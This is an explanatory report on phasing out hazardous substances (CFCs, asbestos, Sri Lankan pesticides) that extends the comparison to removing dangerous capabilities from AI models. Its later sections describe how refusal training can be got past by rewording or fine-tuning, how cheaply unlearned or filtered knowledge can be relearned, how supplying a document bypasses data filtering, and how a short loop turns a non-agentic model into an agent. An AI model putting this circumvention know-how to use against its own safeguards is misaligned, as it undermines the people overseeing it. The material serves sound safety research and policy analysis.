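The FDA has also approved more natural colours, including gardenia blue and beetroot red, so companies have more substitutes. But a dye's source does not determine how harmful it is. CSPI points out that the voluntary programme omits titanium dioxide, a whitener that is not made from petroleum and that the European Union has banned from food because it might damage genes.

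Colour in sweets and cereal is mostly decorative, so a company may reasonably drop a dye on weak evidence of harm, especially if its customers want it to. A legal ban needs stronger evidence because it also binds companies and customers who disagree. A voluntary pledge to drop a dye does not require proof of harm, but the company can abandon it if sales fall.

### What pressure can change

Public pressure can lead companies to stop using a hazardous component early when a tolerable substitute already exists. After 1985, environmental groups attacked the use of CFCs in foam food packaging, and schoolchildren wrote to McDonald's. The EPA brought the groups and the companies together. The companies agreed to stop using CFCs within a year, and in return the groups ended their campaign. They reached agreement quickly partly because the companies could use HCFC-22 in the meantime, which damages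 the ozone layer less than CFCs do but still damages it.

Customers can also make a new substitute less risky to produce. Car manufacturers jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, before it had full regulatory approval. Andersen and colleagues write that this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest earlier than the treaty required.

People who depend on a component can also press to keep it, as some users have done when companies retired AI models. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, and by 1993 American carmakers were worried about the 140 million cars whose air conditioning still needed them. The US government feared that drivers would blame it for higher repair bills, so it asked DuPont to continue production for another year. The carmakers' concern was useful evidence that the transition plan had neglected existing cars, but it was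 irrelevant to whether CFCs destroyed ozone.

Public pressure also cannot make a substitute work. DuPont's electronics solvent failed its toxicity tests just as demand for a replacement was growing, and the electronics companies solved the problem by changing how they cleaned their circuit boards or by no longer cleaning them.

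## What happened after phase-outs

Even a well-supported phase-out can fail if companies ignore the deadline, users switch to something just as dangerous, or people lose a function they needed. Sri Lanka saved tens of thousands of lives with one set of bans and damaged its rice harvest with another.

### Four measures of success

A phase-out has fully succeeded if:

- use of the component fell;
- the harm it caused fell;
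- users still had the function;
- the change lasted.

A phase-out can do well on one measure and badly on another, at least for a time. Lead in Americans' blood fell soon after lead in petrol did, but asbestos disease takes decades to appear. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 2,479 mesothelioma deaths in 1999 and 2,597 in 2015, although the country had almost stopped using asbestos by then. Loss of function is easy to miss because governments record banned substances and deaths but seldom record work that people could no longer do.

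To credit a phase-out with a change, researchers also have to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose factories use 1,000 tonnes of a solvent a year, and use is already falling by 10% a year. After five years, it would be about 590 tonnes without a ban. If a ban takes effect at the start and use falls to 500 tonnes over the same period, the ban accounts for only about 90 tonnes of the 500-tonne drop.

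### The decline of asbestos in the United States

Americans almost entirely stopped using asbestos without a general ban. The figures for 1973 and 2025 come from *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey summary (Flanagan, 2026), and the others come from *Asbestos End-Use Statistics* (Matos and Virta).

| Year | US consumption, tonnes | Share of 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | 100% |
| 1990 | 41,300 | 5.1% |
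| 1991 | 34,800 | 4.3% |
| 1995 | 22,000 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 14,600 | 1.8% |
| 2003 | 4,650 | 0.6% |
| 2025 | 50 | less than 0.01% |

U.S. asbestos consumption had fallen by 96% when the Fifth Circuit overturned most of EPA's ban in 1991. It fell by another 87% over the next twelve years. Flanagan attributes the long decline to health and liability issues, which led manufacturers to adopt other materials and new technology.

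Liability probably mattered most after 1991. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that manufacturers could be liable to insulation workers for failing to warn them about asbestos. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By 2002 about 730,000 people had made claims, costing companies and insurers about $70 billion, according to the research organisation RAND. A company selling a cheap asbestos gasket therefore risked paying damages for a cancer that appeared thirty years later, whether or not EPA won in court.

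Narrower rules contributed to the earlier decline. EPA prohibited most spraying of asbestos insulation in buildings in 1973, and the consumer safety agency banned asbestos wall-patching compounds in 1977. OSHA cut its workplace limit from 5 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1972 to 0.2 in 1986, which made asbestos more expensive to handle. From 1979 companies also knew that EPA was working on a ban, so some may have switched early.

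Substitutes such as glass, cellulose and aramid fibres made the American decline in asbestos use possible, but they don't fully explain it. Other countries could buy them too, and the world still used about 930,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2025, much of it for cement pipe and roofing sheets in Asia. No one has measured how much lawsuits, regulation and better substitutes each contributed to the American decline, and their effects are hard to separate because all three arrived in the same years.

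Liability did not eliminate every use. Chlor-alkali plants have been the only American users of raw asbestos since 2015 at the latest. The 2024 ban probably matters more to them than the lawsuits, and it gives most of the remaining plants until 2029 to switch and the rest until 2036. The figure of 50 tonnes is approximate. It is a five-year average of imports, because the size of companies' stocks is unknown, and it leaves out asbestos in imported products.

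### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and pesticides caused 60–80% of those deaths, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Farming families kept pesticides at home, and many people who swallowed them did so in a crisis they might otherwise have survived. Whether they survived depended heavily on which pesticide they took. In a 2010 study of more than 9,000 patients, Andrew Dawson and colleagues found death rates ranging from zero for some pesticides to over 40% for the deadliest.

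Sri Lanka's government banned the pesticides that killed the most people and left others on sale to farmers. It removed two in 1984, and in 1995 it banned the remaining insecticides in the World Health Organization's most toxic classes. In the records that Darren Roberts and colleagues studied, deaths from endosulfan, an insecticide still on sale, then rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government banned endosulfan that year, and deaths from it fell to three within three years. Between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more pesticides, each over three years.

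By 2005 Sri Lanka's suicide rate was 24 per 100,000. David Gunnell and colleagues found in 2007 that there were 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. The decline did not match changes in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse or the civil war. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites a later estimate that the suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, saving 93,000 lives, mainly because of pesticide regulation.

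The evidence on the most recent bans is more detailed. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* used police records and a regression model to project the 2001–2010 trend forward, then compared the projection with what happened.

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| All | 18.3 | 14.3 |

In 2015 there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend implied (95% confidence interval 574 to 1,389). Suicides by other methods rose by only 2%. They would have risen by about as much as pesticide suicides fell if people had simply switched methods.

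A presidential committee also produced a national suicide prevention strategy in 1998, the law on suicide changed, and hospitals became better at treating poisoning. The projection from earlier years cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the bans, because it has no comparison group of people who could still buy the banned products.

*Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined hospital records of 79,780 patients admitted after deliberate self-poisoning. After Sri Lanka banned highly hazardous pesticides, the proportion of poisonings that involved pesticides fell by 18%, and the death rate among those patients fell by 67%. Bans on some pesticides of low toxicity did not reduce self-poisoning, and the death rate was higher afterwards. Better hospital care alone would not explain this difference,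 since it should have lowered the death rate after both sets of bans. More likely, the death rate was higher after the second set because some people swallowed a more toxic product when the safer one was no longer available.

Sri Lanka's insecticide bans of 1995 and 1998 had little visible effect on farming. In 2008 Gamini Manuweera and colleagues compared the country's crop yields with those of its neighbours and found no drop after the bans. The cost of growing rice varied a lot from year to year, but the changes did not coincide with the bans. National averages could hide losses on particular farms, but farmers as a whole evidently managed with the remaining insecticides.

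### The fertiliser and pesticide ban of 2021

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In May 2021 his government instead stopped imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost at once. Officials cited farmers' health, but the country was also short of foreign currency to pay for imports.

Sri Lanka did not have enough compost to replace synthetic fertiliser. A rice crop may need 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Urea, the most common synthetic fertiliser, is 46% nitrogen, so about 220 kilograms would be enough. Compost often contains only 1–2% nitrogen, so a farmer would need five to ten tonnes, and more in the first year because compost releases its nitrogen slowly. Officials rejected a shipment of organic fertiliser from China after tests found harmful bacteria.

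Farmers had anticipated the problem. Verité Research, a Sri Lankan think tank, surveyed about 1,000 of them in July 2021. Nearly two-thirds supported moving to organic farming in principle, but most of those supporters wanted more than a year to do it. Only about a fifth of farmers said they knew enough about using organic fertilisers.

The government let tea growers import fertiliser again in October and lifted the general ban in late November. By then farmers were already planting the main rice crop. They harvested about 1.9 million tonnes in early 2022, down from 3.1 million a year earlier. The government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation. Tea production in 2022 was about 16% lower than in 2021.

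The ban was probably the main cause of the poor rice harvest, but not the only one. World fertiliser prices had risen sharply during 2021, so farmers might have used less even if imports had stayed legal. The second rice crop of 2022 is weaker evidence against the ban, because the ban had ended months before and Sri Lanka had since defaulted on its foreign debt and was short of fuel as well as fertiliser.

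### Why the two policies ended differently

The availability of substitutes is the most obvious difference between the two policies, but there were several others.

| | Pesticide bans from 1995 | Import ban of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | A few highly toxic pesticides at a time | Synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in general |
| What farmers could use instead | Less toxic pesticides already on sale | Compost and organic products in short supply |
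| Notice | Three years for the 2008–2011 bans | Almost none |
| Evidence of harm | Deaths linked to particular products | Broad concerns about health |
| Rice production | No detectable loss | Main harvest down by more than a third |
| Outcome | Bans stayed in force | Government reversed it after about seven months |

Any of these differences could have contributed. A narrow ban affects fewer farmers and is easier to correct. Plants need nitrogen every season, while a farmer with few pests can sometimes manage without an insecticide. In 1995 the government was not trying to save foreign currency, so it had no reason to ban products that did little harm.

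Longer notice would have helped in 2021, mainly by giving farmers time to find more nitrogen. They could have built up compost supplies, grown crops that fix nitrogen from the air, and tried the new methods on part of their land first. If those sources had still fallen short after ten years, the harvest would have suffered anyway. The best explanation of the lost rice is therefore that farmers lacked a substitute, though the lack of notice made it much harder to develop one.

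### The recovery of the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol has done well on all four measures. According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. People still have refrigerators, insulating foam and asthma inhalers. The effect on the ozone layer is slow because the gases already in the air take decades to break down. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that levels of these gases in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole.

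UN scientific panels assess the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level, if policies stayed in place, by around:

- 2040 for most of the world;
- 2045 over the Arctic;
- 2066 over the Antarctic.

NASA and NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, said in November that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. The executive summary of the next ozone assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

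The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because it also depends on the weather. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). A year later, an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air cold, and the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000 (NOAA, 2026). His estimate is better evidence of the treaty's effect than either year's total, because it compares different chlorine and bromine levels under the same weather.

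The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because governments assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

### The return of CFC-11

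Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, since 2010. Some of the gas still leaked from old buildings and refrigerators, but emissions should have declined slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had instead risen after 2012.

Montzka's team did not need to know who was making the gas. Its method depends on a simple balance:

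*emissions = amount destroyed in the atmosphere − fall in the amount present*

In round numbers, the air held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total fell by 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released the other 50,000, and if it fell by only 37,000, they must have released 63,000. Annual emissions actually rose by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25%, which was more than leaks from old foam could explain.

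The measurements also indicated where the emissions came from. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the new emissions came from the north. In Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

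In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and wind models that tracked polluted air back to its source. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. No one could locate the rest, partly because few stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

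China inspected foam manufacturers, shut down illegal production and tightened enforcement. Global CFC-11 emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to their level before the rise. The violation lasted several years but ended soon after scientists exposed it. Scientists expect it to delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

Official reports would not have revealed any of this, since illegal producers do not report what they make. The atmospheric measurements worked because they did not depend on companies or governments cooperating. Montzka's team also needed the long record from before the violation to recognise the change.

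That kind of monitoring is now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's parties discussed new stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also considered another gap between reports and measurements, this time for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas. They encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis.

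### Which phase-outs people study

CFCs and leaded petrol are famous largely because their phase-outs worked. Historians write less about bans that nobody obeyed or that made little difference. Suppose governments carry out 100 phase-outs and half succeed. If researchers write about 40% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will find 20 successes and 5 failures, and may conclude that phase-outs work 80% of the time.

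Dramatic failures get attention, as Sri Lanka's did in 2021. The cases most likely to be missing are less visible failures, such as a ban that companies evaded without anyone measuring it, or one that governments weakened with exemptions until little was left. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 because they had been measuring the gas for decades, but very few banned chemicals have a worldwide monitoring network.

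Regulators also choose what to ban. If they wait until a cheap substitute is on sale, most of their phase-outs will go smoothly, but that record is weak evidence of how a ban would work without a substitute. Some components would also have disappeared without a ban, as the decline of American asbestos use illustrates.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking for every case of one kind of ban, as Gunnell and colleagues did for pesticides in a 2017 review of studies from around the world. Pesticide suicides fell after national bans in five of the six countries with evidence, all except Greece. Overall suicide rates fell in three of those five. The review could include only countries where someone had studied a ban, but it is a much better guide than Sri Lanka alone to what another country should expect.

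## What counts as a component and a substitute in an AI system

An inspector can measure the mercury in a lamp, and a manufacturer can make a lamp without any. An AI capability, such as answering questions about virology or finding flaws in software, is harder to isolate because a model acquires most of its capabilities together, by learning from an enormous collection of text.

### Four targets for a rule

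A rule meant to reduce the danger from AI could target a capability, a model that has it, a use of it, or a design feature of the system. The table gives invented examples.

| Target | Example of a rule | What people could still have |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No public model may give expert help with making a virus more contagious | The model's other abilities |
| Model | The developer must withdraw a model that can give such help | Other models, including any with the same capability |
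| Use | Nobody may use a model to plan a biological attack | The capability, for lawful purposes |
| Design feature | A model may not order laboratory supplies without a person's approval | The model's knowledge, but not its power to act alone |

An AI system's capabilities and design features are the closest equivalents of a hazardous component, because a developer may be able to leave them out and still offer the product. Withdrawing a whole model also removes its harmless functions. A rule about use leaves the hazard in place and depends on people obeying it.

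Researchers estimate a capability with tests, because it has no weight or concentration to measure. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. The questions are fairly harmless and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A legal limit based on the raw score could penalise a model that guesses well from the options but lacks the dangerous knowledge.

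### Refusal and removal

A language model contains millions or billions of numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the developer adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

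Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge intact. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the view that safety fine-tuning is often only a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. Users can sometimes get past refusal training by rewording a request, and further fine-tuning can undo it. Companies that run a model on their own servers can also screen questions and answers with separate programs. They cannot enforce this screening on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run their own copies without it and the developer cannot recall those copies.

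In the hierarchy of controls, refusal training and screening are barriers around a hazard that is still there. Capability removal is closer to elimination, because it trains or alters a model so that it cannot perform a hazardous task, even for a user who gets past its refusals. Removal is a matter of degree, however, since anyone with the parameters, enough suitable data and enough computing power can teach the model the task again. A removal method therefore has to reduce the hazardous ability, preserve the model's other abilities and ensure that relearning takes a lot of data or computing power.

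### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One of the best known, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alters the model's parameters so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal patterns of numbers, while ordinary text produces nearly the same patterns as before.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested RMU and eight other unlearning methods on three open-weight models. On Qwen3.5, one of these models, RMU cut the score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed at 82.4%. A cruder method, which trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, reduced the biology score to chance but also cut the MMLU score to 28.1%, leaving the model almost useless.

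Ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of RMU's effect. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the altered model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. Its biology score rose to 78.3%, recovering nearly nine-tenths of the reduction, although nobody had tried to restore the knowledge. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes and could undo this kind of removal by accident.

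### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology in three steps:

1. They compiled a list of terms common in documents about biological threats.
2. They searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms.
3. They either discarded all the flagged documents or had a small AI model read them and discard only those it judged hazardous.

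O'Brien and colleagues discarded every flagged document, about 8% of those in the pretraining data. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that did not show the answer options together. The researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

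*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reported a smaller effect. Filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 percentage points above chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models.

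The filter was hard to get right. Anthropic's most accurate classifier on artificial examples needed too much compute to run on all the data, so Chen and colleagues used it to double-check documents that a less compute-intensive one had flagged. Models trained on data filtered with both classifiers scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, and the classifier that did the initial flagging worked better alone.

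Filtering individual tokens from training data can be more precise than discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

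A model still needs refusal training after hazardous material is removed from its training data. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false answers to health questions, which could harm a user who believed them. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model with entire medical documents removed distinguished poorly between medical and ordinary questions, and refused both.

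### How durable filtering is

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier methods applied after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred.

Ten thousand steps is cheap, though. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing this safeguard would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also expected the text to be the main obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP tests and accompanying documents, and expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

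Filtering hazardous information out of training data protects best when that information is hard to get elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out the proteins of viruses. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this clearly reduced the ability to predict how mutations affect viral proteins, though most of the drop came from a single family of viruses. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. However, the missing sequences were easy to get, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing.

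Newer methods may make relearning harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to predict such text badly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The added training also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved with model size.

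A user can also get round filtering without retraining the model, by giving it a document that contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant scientific abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document. O'Brien has warned that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not keep working as models improve.

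Outsiders know little about how companies filter their data. OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. A regulator that required filtering would need access to the data or a reliable test of the finished model.

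### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering the training data withholds hazardous knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer that wanted versions for different users would have to train each one from scratch. Several research groups have therefore tried to confine this knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of the parameters for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those parameters. The model processed some of the other text without using them. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

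Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained with strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method was also less sensitive than filtering to labelling mistakes, because unlabelled biology text still mainly changed the reserved parameters. However, training took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

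Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and trained each on its own subject. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, in models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One training run could replace five separately filtered models with a fifth of the compute. A vetted laboratory could then use the version with virology while the public used the one without, which would be similar to an exemption for an essential use.

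There is less evidence of durability here than for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tested relearning with only about half a million tokens, and expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least part of a removed capability. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

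Both methods require control over pretraining. Jin and colleagues instead started from finished models made up of many small networks, called experts, that use only a few experts to process each token. They added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, deleted those experts, and applied a light form of RMU to what remained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in biology.

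| Model | WMDP biology, original | After removal | After further fine-tuning | MMLU, original | MMLU after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 74.3 | 68.7 |

The removal was thorough, but it lowered general knowledge scores by 4 to 6 points. More than half of that loss was in biology and health subjects, which medical work also needs. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered MMLU scores by less, though Gemma 4's score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6% before fine-tuning restored most of the loss.

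The scores after further fine-tuning apply to a developer who still has the new experts. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the models with those experts attached, so that the experts absorbed much of the hazardous knowledge, and then removed them. Someone who downloads the public version does not have the experts, so anything they teach the model goes into the remaining parameters. The scores therefore do not indicate how well the removal would withstand deliberate retraining by an attacker.

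### Which capabilities a developer can leave out

These methods work best on specialised facts that appear in a small share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to produce abuse or comply with harmful requests. A model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts, and earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model may need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

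Capabilities that overlap with useful ones are harder to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive security work. Both involve finding flaws in code. Jin and colleagues reduced scores on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, but these measure what a model knows about attacks, and a model that programs well may be able to work out an attack it hasn't read about.

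A model may recover even specialised knowledge through reasoning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model can combine harmless facts it has kept to reconstruct a capability it has lost. A model that has lost one dangerous chemical procedure might find another route from ordinary chemistry. This becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning, and removing all knowledge of chemistry would make the model useless to chemists. This risk is a strong reason to test what a model can do as well as what it can recall.

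Most of the experiments used small models and harmless proxies such as medicine, because pretraining a large model many times is too expensive for most researchers. They show that developers can leave out some knowledge with modest drawbacks. They give much less evidence on whether a developer could do the same with a complex skill in one of the most capable models.

### Narrow models as substitutes

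If a developer cannot cleanly remove a capability from a general model, users may be able to do the same job with a different kind of system. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. He considers systems most dangerous when they combine high levels of all three, and argues that people can get most of what they want from AI tools that do not.

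AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the best-known example. It is extremely good at this task, but it cannot write software or run a business, and it takes no action of its own. Biologists use its predictions where they might otherwise have spent months determining a structure in the laboratory, which is good evidence that a narrow system can be very valuable to science.

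AlphaFold is weaker evidence that narrow systems could replace general ones, because it had a well-defined problem and a large public collection of known structures to learn from, which many jobs lack. A lawyer or manager who uses one general model for research, drafting and calculation would need several narrow tools and have to move work between them. As with other functional substitutes, whether a narrow system counts as a substitute depends on how broadly one describes the function. AlphaFold is better than a chatbot at predicting a protein's shape but cannot replace one for general office work.

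Narrow models can also be hazardous. Maiwald and colleagues point out that specialised biological models could help someone design dangerous pathogens, and that developers usually release them with open weights. These models are smaller than general ones, so they are easier to share and modify. Replacing a general model with a narrow biological one might therefore reduce the danger of an AI system acting out of control but leave the danger of misuse in place or increase it.

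### Non-agentic systems as substitutes for agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages, often over many steps without supervision. A non-agentic system answers questions and leaves the actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" of this kind in 2012. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it.

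In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed a more detailed design called Scientist AI. One part develops theories to explain the available data and estimates how likely each is to be true. Another uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. The developers would train the system to explain the world, not to imitate people, please them or pursue goals. A medical researcher could ask how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour and then decide whether to run a trial.

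Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could speed up science without an AI that has goals of its own. It could also supervise agents, which would make it a safeguard for them rather than a substitute. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the estimate was too high. With a limit of 1%, for example, it would block an action with an estimated 3% chance of causing harm.

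The main objection is that agents will outperform tools, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A person who has to read and approve every suggestion slows the system down, so a company that removes the person gains an advantage over its competitors. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and which calculations are worth doing. If Branwen is right, the more the technology improves, the more users will lose by giving up agents.

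A non-agentic system may be easy to convert into an agent. A programmer can write a short loop that prompts a model for the next step, carries it out, returns the result to the model and repeats. Whether a system is agentic therefore depends partly on the software around the model, and a developer that releases the parameters cannot control what software others add. A company that runs the model on its own servers can at least monitor for such use.

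So far, market evidence supports the objection more than the substitute. Developers released many more agents in 2025, and organisations kept adopting them in 2026, which suggests that agents do things that a question-answering system does not. But doubts about reliability and security are a leading reason organisations hesitate to use agents, so some buyers might accept less autonomy in return for more safety. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper described a design but did not test a finished system, so it provides no measure of how much performance those buyers would give up. The strongest version of the proposal would also need guaranteed limits on the behaviour of the most capable models, and researchers do not yet have practical methods for providing them.

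Developers can also reduce an agent's autonomy without eliminating it. They can confine it to a closed computing environment, or let it read files freely but require a person's approval before it deletes one or spends money. The agent then keeps much of its speed on tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse. Requiring approval works less well if the agent asks so often that people stop reading the requests.

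## How AI capabilities have been withdrawn or restricted so far

Companies and governments have withdrawn several AI capabilities or limited who can use them. The companies cut off access without deleting the capabilities from the underlying models. This kind of withdrawal is quick to carry out and to reverse.

### Emotion, gender and age inference at Microsoft

Microsoft's Face API analyzes photographs sent by other companies' programs. It used to estimate the emotion, gender and age of the person pictured. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire these features, along with others that predicted smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up.

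One reason the company gave was that experts do not agree on what emotions are, and that a facial expression does not reliably indicate the same feeling across regions and groups of people. Another was that customers could misuse the predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

Microsoft did not replace the features it retired. If a face is a poor guide to a person's feelings, the emotion-recognition software never worked, and most customers lost little when it was removed. The same was true of triclosan in hand soap. This argument is weaker for age inference, because software can roughly estimate age from a photograph, so the case against it depends more on the risk of misuse.

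Anyone could still use Microsoft's face detection, which finds a face and reports details such as glasses or head position. Microsoft limited face recognition, which identifies a person, to customers and uses it had approved. It kept the retired features in its own Seeing AI app, which describes people and surroundings to blind users.

New customers lost access to Microsoft's face analysis features immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* (Hill, 2022) reported that activists and academics had criticised such software for years. Amazon and Meta were also cutting back on facial recognition (SiliconANGLE, 2022). But Microsoft's decision did not bind its competitors, and customers who still wanted emotion scores could look for another supplier. The decision may therefore have reduced Microsoft's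 contribution to the harm more than it reduced the total harm.

### Open-ended chat for minors at Character.AI

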